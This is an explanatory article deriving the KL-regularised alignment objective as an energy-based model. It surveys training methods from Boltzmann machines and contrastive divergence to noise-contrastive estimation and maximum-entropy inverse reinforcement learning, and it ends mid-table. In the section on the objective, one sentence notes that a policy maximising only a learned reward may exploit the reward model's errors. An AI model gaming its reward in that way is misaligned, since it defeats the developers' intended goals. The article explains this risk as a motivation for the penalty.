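# Energy-Based Models and the Losses Used to Align Language Models

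## What is an energy-based model, and why is the aim of alignment training one?

An energy-based model is a probability distribution defined by a function that gives each possible output a number, called its energy. Outputs with lower energy are more probable. The idea comes from statistical physics, and machine-learning researchers have applied it to images, handwriting, speech and text. In alignment training, developers adjust a language model that has already learned to predict text so that its answers suit what people want from it. The objective they usually state for this stage has an exact mathematical solution, which is an energy-based model. Research on training such models, which dates back to the Boltzmann machines of the 1980s, is therefore relevant to training chatbots, though how much of it applies is less obvious than the formula suggests.

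### Energies and probabilities

A language model assigns a probability, π(y|x), to each possible response y given a prompt x. Software splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and at each position the network computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The product of the probabilities of the tokens in y is π(y|x). The token probabilities at each position add up to one, so the probabilities of all complete responses also add up to one. This property is normalisation, and a language model has it by construction. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that improves behaviour by trial and reward, a policy is a rule for choosing actions. In alignment work, the policy is the language model in training.

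*A Tutorial on Energy-Based Learning* (LeCun, Chopra and colleagues, 2006) treats the energy E(x,y) as a measure of how well an output y fits an input x, with lower energy for a better fit. Energies need not sum to a fixed total, and their units are arbitrary, so an energy of 3 can be interpreted only by comparing it with the energies of other outputs.

Physicists turn energies into probabilities with the Boltzmann distribution, which describes how often a system at a fixed temperature occupies each of its possible states. The probability of a state falls exponentially as its energy rises. For responses to a prompt, at a temperature of one, the rule is

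p(y|x) = exp(−E(x,y)) / Z(x), where Z(x) = Σ exp(−E(x,y)).

Here exp(a) is the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power a, and Σ means a sum over all possible responses. Z(x) is the partition function, a name machine-learning researchers borrowed from physics, and dividing by it makes the probabilities of all responses to x add up to one. The exponential makes every score positive and turns differences in energy into ratios of probability, so a response whose energy is one unit lower is about 2.718 times as probable. Adding 10 to every energy doesn't change the probabilities, because the top and bottom of the fraction shrink by the same factor.

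Song and Kingma (2021) explain in *How to Train Your Energy-Based Models* that almost any network can serve as an energy function, but that exact probabilities and exact samples are generally out of reach because of Z. An autoregressive model, which generates a sequence piece by piece as language models do, offers both but must have a particular form. LeCun and colleagues advised against computing probabilities that a task does not need. For example, a robot that has to steer left or right needs only the option with the lowest energy. Text generation is harder because a language model normally produces an answer by drawing at random from its distribution.

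### The objective

Suppose every response y to a prompt x has a reward r(x,y), a number that is higher for better responses. A reward is a negative energy. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the reward comes from a second network, the reward model, which developers train on people's choices between pairs of responses. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, it comes from a check, such as whether the final answer to a math problem is right. According to *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026), both kinds of training share one objective and differ only in where the reward comes from.

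Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) show in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that if a policy is trained only to maximise its average reward, and one response has the highest reward, the best policy puts all its probability on that response and gives it every time. They call this distribution collapse, and it would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. They grant that there is a case for wanting only the best answer in translation or summarisation, but argue that a full distribution lets users measure how uncertain the model is, and that the single most probable output is often a poor one.

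Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from a fixed reference model, which is usually the policy's starting point. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives another reason for the penalty: reward models make errors, and a policy that maximises only the learned score may exploit those errors.

The penalty is a KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler), a measure of how far one distribution is from another. For two distributions p and q over the same responses,

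KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(y) log( p(y) / q(y) ),

with natural logarithms. In words: draw responses from p, ask how many times more probable each one is under p than under q, and average the logarithm of the answer. The result is never negative, and it is zero only when p and q are identical. The reason is that log u never exceeds u − 1, with equality only at u = 1. Put u = q(y)/p(y) and average under p, and the average of the logarithm comes to at most 1 − 1 = 0; the KL divergence is that average with its sign reversed. The order of the two distributions matters, since KL(p ‖ q) and KL(q ‖ p) are in general different numbers.

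With π_ref for the reference model, the objective for one prompt is the expected reward minus β times the KL divergence from the policy to the reference model:

J(π) = Σ π(y|x) r(x,y) − β KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Developers choose the positive number β, and a smaller β lets the reward move the policy further. Training averages J over many prompts, but if the policy can be any distribution, we can solve the problem for each prompt separately.

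### The optimum, step by step

Write out the KL divergence and collect everything under one sum:

J(π) = −β Σ π(y|x) { log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) − r(x,y)/β }.

Since r(x,y)/β is the logarithm of exp(r(x,y)/β), it can move inside the other logarithm. Call the product of the reference probability and this exponential the weight of a response, w(x,y) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β). Then

J(π) = −β Σ π(y|x) log( π(y|x) / w(x,y) ).

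This has the shape of a KL divergence, except that the weights need not add up to one. Their sum is a partition function, Z(x) = Σ w(x,y). Dividing each weight by it gives a proper distribution, the target distribution:

π_target(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x).

Now replace w(x,y) by Z(x) π_target(y|x). The logarithm splits into two parts. The part with Z(x) is the same for every response, and the policy's probabilities add up to one, so it comes out of the sum:

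J(π) = β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π_target).

The first term depends on the prompt, the reference model and the reward, but not on the policy. The second reaches its maximum, zero, when the policy equals the target distribution, so the target distribution is the optimal policy. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) give the full derivation in *Direct Preference Optimization* and credit the result to earlier work. Their paper introduced a loss for training the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. In *Towards Efficient Exact Optimization of Language Model Alignment*, Ji, Lu and colleagues (2024) take the last equation above as their starting point. They treat alignment as matching one distribution to another and call the optimum an energy-based model.

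For example, suppose a prompt has only three possible responses, A, B and C. The reference model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, their rewards are 0, 1 and 2, and β = 1.

| Response | Reference probability | Reward | exp(reward/β) | Weight | Target probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0 | 1.000 | 0.500 | 0.179 |
| B | 0.3 | 1 | 2.718 | 0.815 | 0.292 |
| C | 0.2 | 2 | 7.389 | 1.478 | 0.529 |
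| Sum | 1 | | | Z = 2.793 | 1 |

The target reverses the order of the three responses. A has a reward of zero but still keeps nearly a fifth of the probability. The table evaluates the objective for three candidate policies. For each one, the last two columns add up to log Z = 1.027, apart from rounding, as the derivation requires.

| Policy | Expected reward | KL to reference | Objective J | KL to target |
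|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at the reference model | 0.700 | 0 | 0.700 | 0.327 |
| Always answer C | 2.000 | 1.609 | 0.391 | 0.637 |
| Follow the target | 1.350 | 0.323 | 1.027 | 0 |

Always answering C earns the most reward but scores worse than no training. The table also shows that the KL divergence depends on direction, since it is 0.323 from the target to the reference model and 0.327 from the reference model to the target.

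Lowering β strengthens the reward's effect. The probability of C rises to 0.801 at β = 0.5 and passes 0.9999 at β = 0.1, which is close to the collapse that Korbak and colleagues describe. Answers that tie for the highest reward share the probability instead. Dai and Du (2026), in *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning*, observe that when the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the target becomes the reference model restricted to correct answers as β approaches zero, and those answers keep their relative probabilities.

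There are two ways to read the target as an energy-based model. The first puts the reference model into the energy, so that E(x,y) = −log π_ref(y|x) − r(x,y)/β. In the example, the energies of A, B and C are then 0.693, 0.204 and −0.391, and the Boltzmann formula gives the target probabilities. The second leaves the reference model in front of the exponential as a base measure, meaning the distribution that remains when all rewards are equal. Dai and Du call this form a residual energy-based model. In this form, a response with zero probability under the reference model clearly stays at zero, whatever its reward. Tan and Hong (2025), in *A Theoretical Lens for RL-Tuned Language Models via Energy-Based Models*, also use the base-measure reading, and stress that the form follows from the objective, whichever algorithm a developer uses to pursue it.

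The parameter β acts as the temperature here, so a large β means a flatter distribution. Physicists, and LeCun and colleagues after them, use the same letter for the inverse of temperature, so a large β in the older literature means a sharper distribution.

### Why the formula is not enough

With three responses, Z is a sum of three terms. With real text, the number of terms grows exponentially with the length of the response. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^470 sequences of 100 tokens, so computing the sum is infeasible, because each sequence would need a probability from the reference model and a reward.

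We can instead estimate the sum by sampling, because Z(x) is also the average of exp(r(x,y)/β) over responses drawn from the reference model. But rare responses can dominate this average. Suppose β = 1, every response has reward 0 except one with reward 20, and the reference model produces that one once in a million draws. Then Z is about 486, almost entirely because of that response. A thousand draws will almost certainly miss it and give an estimate of exactly 1. Real rewards are rarely so uneven, but Rafailov and colleagues also judged that estimating Z takes a lot of computation, and gave that as the reason the formula is hard to use directly.

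Sampling from the target is similarly difficult. A language model generates text from left to right, so sampling this way requires the target's probability for each next token. Suppose A and C begin with the same word and B begins with a different one. The target probability of the shared word is 0.179 + 0.529 = 0.708, and computing it requires the rewards of both A and C. In real text, the sum includes every possible continuation, which makes it as intractable as Z, as Dai and Du point out.

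Some methods can sample from the target without knowing Z. Rejection sampling draws a complete response from the reference model and keeps it with probability exp((r − r_max)/β), where r_max is the highest possible reward. The kept responses are exact samples from the target. The method keeps about 38 per cent of draws in the three-response example, which is workable, but only about one in a million in the example with the rare response. Markov chain Monte Carlo methods move from one candidate to the next by random steps and need only ratios of probabilities, in which Z cancels. But according to *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models* (Blondel, Sander and colleagues, 2025), these samplers are hard to run in parallel, and in practice people stop them before they converge, so the samples are not truly independent draws from the target.

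Blondel and colleagues call it a paradox that we train a policy when the best one is already known. Their answer is that the best policy is an energy-based model, which is hard to sample from efficiently, and training distils it into an autoregressive model that is easy to sample from. The result is only an approximation, because the derivation allowed the policy to be any distribution, whereas a real policy is a network with a limited set of weights. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* adds that practical algorithms often optimise substitutes for the objective. When the policy cannot match the target exactly, the order of the arguments in the KL divergence affects which errors remain. Minimising KL(π ‖ π_target), as the objective does, favours a policy that concentrates on the target's main peaks, while Ji and colleagues argue that the opposite order spreads probability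 across the peaks and into the gaps between them.

The formula also does not describe the path that training takes. Other researchers had measured that expected reward rises during training roughly in line with the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their account, which is based on the same target, does not explain this pattern.

Most methods for training energy-based models exist because the model has a partition function, Z, that nobody can compute. A language model's probabilities sum to one throughout training, and in alignment the unknown Z belongs to the target distribution instead. This raises the question of which energy-based modelling practices still apply when the model being trained is a normalised language model.

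## How did researchers train models they could not normalise?

The standard way to fit a probability model is maximum likelihood, adjusting the model's weights to make the observed data as probable as possible. For an energy-based model, the right adjustment depends on how Z changes with the weights, and Z is a sum that nobody can compute. Researchers have approximated this dependence, avoided it, and in one case treated Z as another number for the model to learn.

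### The likelihood gradient

Leave prompts aside for the moment and take a model of outputs alone, p(y) = exp(−E(y)) / Z. Let θ be one of the weights that determine the energy. Training needs the derivative of log p(y) with respect to θ, which tells us whether raising θ makes y more or less probable. The derivatives for all the weights together are the gradient. Taking logarithms,

log p(y) = −E(y) − log Z.

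The derivative of log Z is the derivative of Z divided by Z. Since Z is a sum of exponentials,

∂ log Z / ∂θ = Σ [ exp(−E(y′)) / Z ] × ( −∂E(y′)/∂θ ) = −Σ p(y′) ∂E(y′)/∂θ.

The square bracket is the model's own probability for y′, so the sum is an average over samples from the model. Averaging log p(y) over the data then gives

gradient of the log-likelihood = (average of ∂E/∂θ over model samples) − (average of ∂E/∂θ over data).

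Each gradient ascent step on the log-likelihood lowers the energy of the data and raises the energy of the model's current samples. When the samples match the data, these two effects cancel on average and learning stops.

Suppose each of the three responses in the earlier example, A, B and C, has its own adjustable energy. Their proportions in the data are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, while the model gives them probabilities of 0.179, 0.292 and 0.529. The derivative with respect to each energy is the model's probability minus the data's proportion, which is −0.321 for A, −0.008 for B and 0.329 for C. Training therefore lowers A's energy, raises C's and barely changes B's.

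The formula no longer contains Z, but it requires samples from the model, which take a lot of computation to draw. Dai and Du show that most of the later methods have a gradient of the same form, but replace the model's samples with "negative samples" that take less computation. The gradient is wrong to the extent that these negatives differ from what the model would produce.

### Boltzmann machines and contrastive divergence

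Ackley, Hinton and Sejnowski (1985), in *A Learning Algorithm for Boltzmann Machines*, used this gradient to train networks of simple units that are either on or off. A link between units i and j has a weight w_ij, which is the same in both directions. With s_i equal to 1 when unit i is on and 0 when it is off, the energy of the whole network is

E = −Σ w_ij s_i s_j,

summed over pairs. A positive weight makes it cheaper for both units to be on together. Each unit repeatedly switches itself on with probability 1/(1 + exp(−ΔE/T)), where ΔE is the energy the network saves by having it on and T is a temperature. After enough of these updates, the network visits its states with the frequencies of the Boltzmann distribution.

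The derivative of E with respect to w_ij is −s_i s_j, so the likelihood gradient becomes a simple rule. Researchers ran the network with its visible units fixed to the data and measured how often units i and j were on together. They then let the network run freely and measured the same thing. They changed w_ij in proportion to the first frequency minus the second. Ackley and colleagues found it surprising that this rule improves the fit of the entire network using only information available at the two ends of each link. The rule also trains hidden units, which do not appear in the data. A network needs these to learn, for example, that an even number of three visible units must be on, because links between pairs of visible units cannot enforce that.

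Both measurements are valid only at equilibrium. The network takes a long time to reach equilibrium at low temperatures, so the researchers started at a high temperature and lowered it gradually, a procedure called annealing. Even so, they described their algorithm as very slow.

Hinton (2002), in *Training Products of Experts by Minimizing Contrastive Divergence*, pointed out a further problem that remains even with enough compute to reach equilibrium. The samples come from all over the model's distribution, so their average is noisy enough to obscure the gradient, and the amount of noise depends on the weights. He compared this to sand on a vibrating sheet of tin, which gathers where the sheet is still although no average force pushes it there. The weights similarly drift towards settings that produce less noise.

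His remedy was to start the sampler at a data point and stop it almost immediately. In a restricted Boltzmann machine, where links run only between visible and hidden units, one round samples all the hidden units given the data, then all the visible units given the hidden ones. The resulting slightly distorted copy of the data point serves as the negative sample. If the model were perfect, the sampler would leave the distribution of the data unchanged. Any systematic drift in the first step therefore shows how the model distorts the data, and the update counteracts that drift. Because each copy stays close to its original, much of the noise cancels in the subtraction.

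The quantity that this procedure tries to reduce is the contrastive divergence,

KL(data ‖ model) − KL(copies ‖ model).

Contrastive divergence is never negative, because a step of the sampler cannot take the distribution further from equilibrium. Its exact gradient has a third term, because the samples produced by that step depend on the model's weights. Hinton left that term out because in his simulations it was small and seldom opposed the other two, so the case for the method is partly empirical.

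Short sampling runs, such as a single step from the data, would also miss any region far from the data to which the model might give high probability. Hinton thought such regions unlikely if the log-probability varies smoothly, and suggested occasional long runs to find and remove them. Dai and Du still list this problem as a drawback of the method. Smoothness is also harder to assume for text, where changing a single word can turn a sensible sentence into nonsense.

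Another option is to keep the samplers running from one update to the next. *Revisiting Energy Based Models as Policies* (Singh, Tu and Sindhwani, 2023) notes that this is hard to do with models that depend on an input, because each input would need its own sampler. The same problem arises with a chatbot, where each prompt is a separate input.

### Losses that need no probabilities

If normalisation is optional, as LeCun and colleagues held, maximum likelihood is only one loss among several, and for many tasks it is enough that the right output has a lower energy than the wrong ones. A margin loss asks for exactly that. For a correct output y and a wrong output y′, a typical one is

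max( 0, m + E(x,y) − E(x,y′) ),

where m is the gap we want. With m = 1, a correct answer at energy 2 and a wrong one at 2.4 give a loss of 0.6, and the loss disappears once the wrong answer reaches 3. Adding a constant to all the energies for an input changes nothing, so Z(x) never comes up.

The wrong output is usually the one that the model currently rates best, or one that combines low energy with a large error. Dai and Du describe this as the likelihood gradient with the average over model samples replaced by a single output. The method therefore works wherever we can search for low-energy outputs, even if we cannot sample from the model, but the energies no longer correspond to probabilities. Widening a gap that already exceeds m does not reduce the loss, so a slightly implausible wrong answer and an absurd one may end up with the same energy. This is acceptable for a system that picks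 one label, but less so for one that has to generate varied text at the right frequencies.

### Noise contrastive estimation

In *Noise-contrastive estimation* (2010), Gutmann and Hyvärinen proposed recovering real probabilities without sampling from the model, by training it to distinguish data from artificial noise with a known distribution. They gave the full theory in a longer paper, *Noise-Contrastive Estimation of Unnormalized Statistical Models, with Applications to Natural Image Statistics* (2012).

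Let p_d be the unknown distribution of the data and p_n the noise distribution, and mix k noise samples with every data sample. Write the model as

log p_m(y) = −E(y) − c,

where c is an ordinary trainable number that should end up equal to log Z. Suppose someone hands us a sample y from the mixture. If the model were right, then by Bayes' rule the probability that y is data would be

h(y) = p_m(y) / ( p_m(y) + k p_n(y) ) = σ( log p_m(y) − log p_n(y) − log k ),

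where σ(a) = 1/(1 + exp(−a)) is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. NCE adjusts E and c to maximise the average of log h(y) over the data plus k times the average of log(1 − h(y)) over the noise. This is logistic regression, the most common method for a two-way classification.

To see why it recovers the data's distribution, consider a single output y and treat h(y) as free. Its contribution to the objective is

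p_d(y) log h + k p_n(y) log(1 − h).

Setting the derivative to zero gives the best classifier's odds, h/(1 − h) = p_d(y) / ( k p_n(y) ), which is the density ratio of data to noise divided by k. The model's odds are p_m(y) / ( k p_n(y) ) by construction, so the two are equal only if p_m(y) = p_d(y). Since we know p_n, learning the ratio also gives us p_d.

Suppose A, B and C make up 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 of the data, the noise is uniform, and k = 1. When the best classifier sees A, it assigns a probability of 0.5/(0.5 + 0.333) = 0.6 that the sample came from the data rather than the noise. The odds are therefore 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and multiplying them by A's noise probability of one third recovers its data proportion of 0.5.

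NCE does not require p_m to sum to one, but at the optimum p_m matches p_d, which does. Maximum likelihood cannot learn c this way, because lowering c always raises the apparent probability of every data point, so c would fall without limit. In NCE, setting c too low also makes the noise look like data, and the classifier's extra errors on the noise offset its gains on the data.

Gutmann and Hyvärinen proved that the estimates are consistent, meaning that they converge to the true values as the data grow. The proof requires that the model family contains the true distribution and that the noise can produce any value the data can take, along with some technical conditions. In their simulations with a model of four mixed signals, for which the correct normaliser was known, estimating c made almost no difference to the accuracy of the other parameters. Increasing the noise samples per data point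 from one to ten cut the squared error by 53 per cent, and increasing them from ten to a hundred cut it by a further 18 per cent.

Choosing the noise is harder, because a classifier can separate the data from very different noise without learning much. For example, if the data are English sentences and the noise is strings of random words, the model soon learns that English has articles and verbs, and its log-odds on a typical sentence might rise to 10. The gradient from a data point carries a factor of 1 − h, which is now about 0.00005, so training almost stops before the model has learned what separates a likely sentence from an odd but grammatical one. Noise that resembles the data avoids this by keeping the classification difficult.

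Gutmann and Hyvärinen called this intuition only partly justified. They showed that if the noise has exactly the data's distribution and the model is already normalised, the squared error is twice that of maximum likelihood with k = 1, and only 1.1 times with k = 10. But they found it difficult to identify the best noise for a given k. Their theory also implies that the choice of noise stops mattering as k grows, but k must be large enough. In their simulations with 10 to 80 dimensions, a fixed k did worse as the dimension rose, while increasing k in proportion to the dimension kept the error at about two to four times that of maximum likelihood. Text has far more possible outputs than these problems. Singh and colleagues, who trained energy-based models to control robots, regard the design of the noise as the most critical factor in practice. They trained a second, simpler generative model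 alongside the first to supply the noise.

### When every context has its own normaliser

The models so far have each had a single normaliser, Z. A model that predicts the next word from the preceding ones has a different normaliser, Z(x), for every context x, so binary NCE would need a separate constant for each context. A vocabulary of 10,000 words gives 10^12 possible three-word contexts.

Researchers met this problem when they applied NCE to neural language models. The sum runs over one vocabulary, so it is feasible, but evaluating it at every position of the training text took a lot of computation at the time. According to *Noise Contrastive Estimation and Negative Sampling for Conditional Models* (Ma and Collins, 2018), Mnih and Teh started in 2012 with one constant per context, found this unwieldy, and set all the constants to zero, which assumes that Z(x) = 1 for every context x.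 They reported that this worked well but did not explain why.

Another form of NCE avoids the assumption. Hide one real output among k noise outputs and ask the model which one is real. If the outputs are y_0 to y_k, Bayes' rule gives the probability that y_i is the real one as

P(i) = [ p(y_i|x) / p_n(y_i) ] / Σ_j [ p(y_j|x) / p_n(y_j) ].

Each p(y_j|x) contains the same factor 1/Z(x), so it cancels, leaving exp(−E(x,y_i)) / p_n(y_i) divided by the sum of the same expression over all the candidates. This is the ranking form of NCE, which Jozefowicz and colleagues introduced for language modelling in 2016. A gradient step lowers the energy of the real output and raises the energies of all the candidates, each weighted by P(i). That weighted average approximates the average over model samples in the likelihood gradient, more closely as k grows. The model doesn't learn a normalising constant,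 so computing actual probabilities requires estimating Z(x) separately.

Ma and Collins proved that the ranking form is consistent for any number of noise samples, even one, however Z(x) varies across contexts. The binary form with a single constant is consistent if Z(x) is the same for every context, which amounts to requiring a scoring function flexible enough to absorb the normaliser. They also gave a small example where the binary form fails, with two equally common contexts and two outputs. The unnormalised weights exp(−E) of the outputs are 1 and 3 in the first context and 3 and 3 in the second, so the normalisers are 4 and 6. The model has one parameter for the weight of 1 and another shared by all three weights of 3. The true probabilities of the outputs with weight 3 are 3/4, 1/2 and 1/2, and with only one constant, the shared parameter converges to their average, 7/12. The other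 parameter converges to the correct value, 1/4. Even with unlimited data, the model therefore puts the odds in the first context at 3 to 7 instead of the true 1 to 3.

Ma and Collins tested how much this matters in practice by training recurrent neural networks of three sizes on the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of news text, with up to 1,600 noise words per real word. They measured perplexity on held-out text. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing among, so lower is better. In half of the runs below, they added a penalty that pushes Z(x) towards 1.

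| Training method | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 111.5 | 82.7 | 78.4 |
| Ranking NCE | 110.6 | 81.7 | 77.5 |
| Binary NCE | 104.8 | 81.5 | 75.9 |
| Maximum likelihood with penalty | 105.4 | 79.9 | 77.0 |
| Ranking NCE with penalty | 105.4 | 79.8 | 75.0 |
| Binary NCE with penalty | 104.8 | 82.5 | 75.7 |

Without the penalty, binary NCE did best at every network size, despite its weaker guarantee. Ma and Collins infer that the networks were flexible enough to keep Z(x) roughly constant by themselves, which would also explain why setting it to one worked for Mnih and Teh. Adding the penalty to maximum likelihood closed most of its gap with binary NCE in the small network and put it ahead in the medium one, so much of the binary form's advantage probably came from pushing the normaliser towards a constant. With the penalty, the ranking form was ahead in the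 two larger networks but not in the smallest.

### Word vectors and matching pairs

Some researchers used the same losses without wanting a probability model. Word2vec, which Mikolov and colleagues published in 2013, gives each word a vector (a list of numbers) such that words used in similar ways have similar vectors. Its skip-gram version scores a word w and a nearby word v by the inner product of their vectors, which is the sum of the products of matching entries. A method they called negative sampling trains this score to separate pairs that occur in real text from pairs in which v is a random word, with k random words for each real one.

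In binary NCE the log-odds would include a trainable constant and a −log k. Word2vec uses the inner product alone, and Dai and Du work out the consequence. At the optimum,

inner product = log [ p(w,v) / ( p(w) p_n(v) ) ] − log k.

The first term measures how much more often the two words occur together than they would if v were drawn from the noise. If the noise followed the ordinary word frequencies, this term would be their pointwise mutual information, a standard measure of association, but word2vec raises those frequencies to the power 3/4, which makes rare words more common in the noise. The fixed shift of −log k is what remains of the missing constant. With k = 5, a pair that occurs together as often as it would under the noise gets an inner product of −1.61, and a pair that occurs five times as often gets zero. This shift doesn't affect comparisons between words, but the scores are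 not log-probabilities.

InfoNCE applies the ranking form of noise-contrastive estimation to matching pairs, such as an image x and its caption y. The other captions in the batch serve as noise. The image model CLIP learns to pick the right caption for each image and the right image for each caption. Because the noise captions come from the overall distribution of captions, p(y), the score learns the ratio p(y|x)/p(y), up to a factor that depends on x. The batch already supplies the noise, so no extra sampling is needed, but Dai and Du note that the gradient is biased for small batches, which is why these methods depend on large ones.

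Changing the loss can remove its guarantee. Roboticists had trained energy-based policies with an objective inspired by InfoNCE, and several groups had reported that training was unstable. Singh and colleagues found that the objective's optimum is generally wrong even with unlimited data. When they replaced it with ranking NCE and a learned noise model, the resulting policies matched or beat diffusion models, the leading alternative, on tasks such as pushing blocks.

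### Scoring whole sentences

Predicting one word at a time needs a sum over the vocabulary. An energy for a whole sentence needs a sum over all sentences, which is the infeasible kind. Around 2000, Ronald Rosenfeld and colleagues tried this with whole-sentence maximum-entropy models:

p(s) = p_0(s) exp( Σ λ_i f_i(s) ) / Z.

Here p_0 is an existing language model, each f_i is a feature of the sentence s, and the λ_i are trainable weights. A feature can be anything computable from the complete sentence, including properties that are awkward to express one word at a time, such as whether it has a main verb. The name refers to the principle of choosing, among all distributions that give the features the required averages, the one with the highest entropy, meaning the most spread out. The solution is an exponential of a weighted sum of features. When there is a starting model p_0, the corresponding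 rule is to choose the distribution closest to p_0 in KL divergence that still gives the required averages, which puts p_0 in front of the exponential. Researchers later used the maximum entropy principle to infer rewards from behaviour.

Z is a single constant here, so it cancels when we compare two candidate sentences, as a speech recogniser does. Training takes more computation because the likelihood gradient requires sampling complete sentences from the model.

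Normalised models that predict the next token became the standard instead. Computing next-token probabilities from an energy-based model requires a sum over all possible continuations, which is intractable. An autoregressive network avoids that sum by outputting one number per token and learning to make those numbers act as if the continuations had been summed. Normalising them takes only a sum over the vocabulary, so training can maximise the exact likelihood, and the model can generate text in a single pass without waiting for a sampler to reach equilibrium.

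Dai and Du identify two drawbacks of this approach and explain why they are minor for text. The first is that someone has to choose the order in which to generate the parts, but text already comes in an order. The second is that the network has to be very flexible, because the sums over continuations can be complicated functions of everything written so far, even if the underlying energy is simple. The transformer, the architecture behind current language models, is flexible enough. It reads the entire preceding text and, in training, computes the predictions for every position of a passage at once. Once the sum over the vocabulary became practical to compute, language models had little reason to use NCE.

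Researchers later brought back whole-sequence energies as an addition to such models. In 2020 Yuntian Deng and colleagues proposed residual energy-based models of text, which have Rosenfeld's form with a neural language model as p_0 and a second neural network supplying the energy E that corrects it. They trained the energy by NCE and used the language model itself as the noise. This is about the best noise available, because a good language model's output is already close to human text. It also simplifies the classifier. When p_n = p_0, the log-odds that a text is human rather than generated become −E(y) − log Z − log k, so a classifier trained to detect machine-written text learns E up to a constant.

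Sampling from this model is again intractable, but a practical substitute is to draw several complete texts from p_0 and pick one with probability proportional to exp(−E). Dai and Du point out that the ranking form of NCE, with p_0 as its noise, maximises a lower bound on the likelihood of this procedure, even if no setting of the weights fits the data perfectly. The drawback is that producing each text requires generating several candidates.

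If we add a prompt and replace −E(y) with r(x,y)/β, Deng and colleagues' model becomes the target distribution of alignment training. They learned the energy by comparing human text with the language model's own, so it corrects the language model towards the data. A reward needs a different source because it describes what people want from a response, which may differ from what they usually write.

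## How did learning a reward come to use the same exponential form?

A reward can be learned from people's behaviour. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) reverses ordinary reinforcement learning. It starts from recordings of an expert at work and looks for a reward that would explain them. Roboticists wanted this because many rewards are hard to write down. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, remarked that they could drive competently but could not say exactly how to weigh a safe following distance against a reasonable speed or a slight preference for the middle lane.

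Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, identified the main obstacle, which they called degeneracy: many different rewards make the same behaviour optimal. A reward of zero everywhere is always one of them, because every policy then earns the same amount. Doubling every reward also leaves the best policy unchanged. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, regard differences of scale as harmless, but point out that two rewards can agree in every recorded situation and make different actions optimal elsewhere. For example, recordings of a driver who never met a flooded road contain no evidence about the reward for driving through one. They add that asking people to compare options can avoid this ambiguity, though it takes them more effort. Ng and Russell's remedy was a heuristic that picks the reward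 under which the expert's policy outperforms the alternatives by the widest margin.

### Matching the expert without extra assumptions

Abbeel and Ng showed how to imitate the expert without identifying the expert's reward. They assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as collisions or time spent in the middle lane. A policy's average reward then depends only on its average feature totals, so a policy that matches the expert's averages earns the same average reward, whatever the true weights are. But many policies, and many random mixtures of policies, match those averages, and the method gives no principled reason to prefer one of them.

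Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) supplied a reason in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They considered probability distributions over trajectories τ, which are complete sequences of situations and actions, such as whole taxi routes. They chose the distribution with the highest entropy, −Σ p(τ) log p(τ), among those whose average features match the expert's. This follows the maximum entropy principle behind Rosenfeld's sentence models. Any other choice would favour some trajectories over others without support from the features.

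Write f_i(τ) for the total of feature i along τ. To maximise the entropy, attach a multiplier θ_i to the condition on each feature and another, λ, to the condition that the probabilities add up to one. Setting the derivative with respect to p(τ) to zero gives

−log p(τ) − 1 + Σ θ_i f_i(τ) + λ = 0,

and therefore

p(τ) = exp( Σ θ_i f_i(τ) ) / Z(θ).

The weighted sum in the exponent is the trajectory's reward, r(τ), so the multipliers are the reward weights. The distribution is an energy-based model with energy −r(τ), so trajectories with equal rewards are equally probable.

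Suppose three routes to the same place have 0, 1 and 2 left turns, and a driver averages 0.6 left turns per trip. Using the routes in proportions of 0.4, 0.6 and 0 gives this average, and so does using them in proportions of 0.7, 0 and 0.3. Each option excludes one route, although the average gives no reason to. The maximum-entropy proportions are 0.554, 0.292 and 0.154, and the corresponding reward is −0.640 per left turn.

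To find the weights, Ziebart and colleagues maximised the likelihood of the recorded trajectories. The gradient is the one that Ackley and colleagues used for Boltzmann machines, and with a weighted sum of features it becomes

gradient for θ_i = (expert's average of f_i) − (model's average of f_i).

With a weight of zero, the model in the example gives the three routes equal probability and averages one left turn. The gradient is the demonstrated average minus the model's average, 0.6 − 1 = −0.4, so training lowers the weight until the two averages match.

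This also deals with the all-zero reward. Under the exponential model, a zero reward implies that the expert chooses among all trajectories at random, which describes a skilled driver badly. The scale of the reward now matters because it determines how often the expert makes mistakes. Ziebart and colleagues removed much of the ambiguity by assuming a particular relation between how much reward a mistake loses and how often the expert makes it, but human choices may not follow that relation.

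### Taxi routes in Pittsburgh

Ziebart and colleagues tested the method on GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, covering more than 100,000 miles over 12 weeks. The road network had over 300,000 segments and 900,000 transitions between them. After discarding trips that were too short, too noisy or went in circles, they trained on a fifth of the remaining trips and tested on the other 7,403. They described each route with 22 features, based on its miles by road type, speed and number of lanes, and the number of turns of each kind.

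They computed the partition function by working backwards from the destination. For each road segment, they summed exp(reward) over the ways to finish the trip from there, reusing the sums already computed for the segments ahead. The probability of a turn is its share of the sum at that junction. The logarithm of the sum is the segment's soft value, a measure of the rewards still obtainable. During training, they sped this up by considering only a fixed set of reasonably good routes.

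The table compares the most likely route under each model with the route the driver took. Maximum-margin planning fits rewards so that the recorded route scores higher than all others by a clear margin. In the action-based model, the probability of each turn is proportional to the exponential of the reward of the best route that follows it.

| Model | Average distance matched | Trips at least 90% matched | Average log-probability of the driver's route |
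|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.38% | 43.12% | not available |
| Maximum-margin planning | 75.29% | 46.56% | not available |
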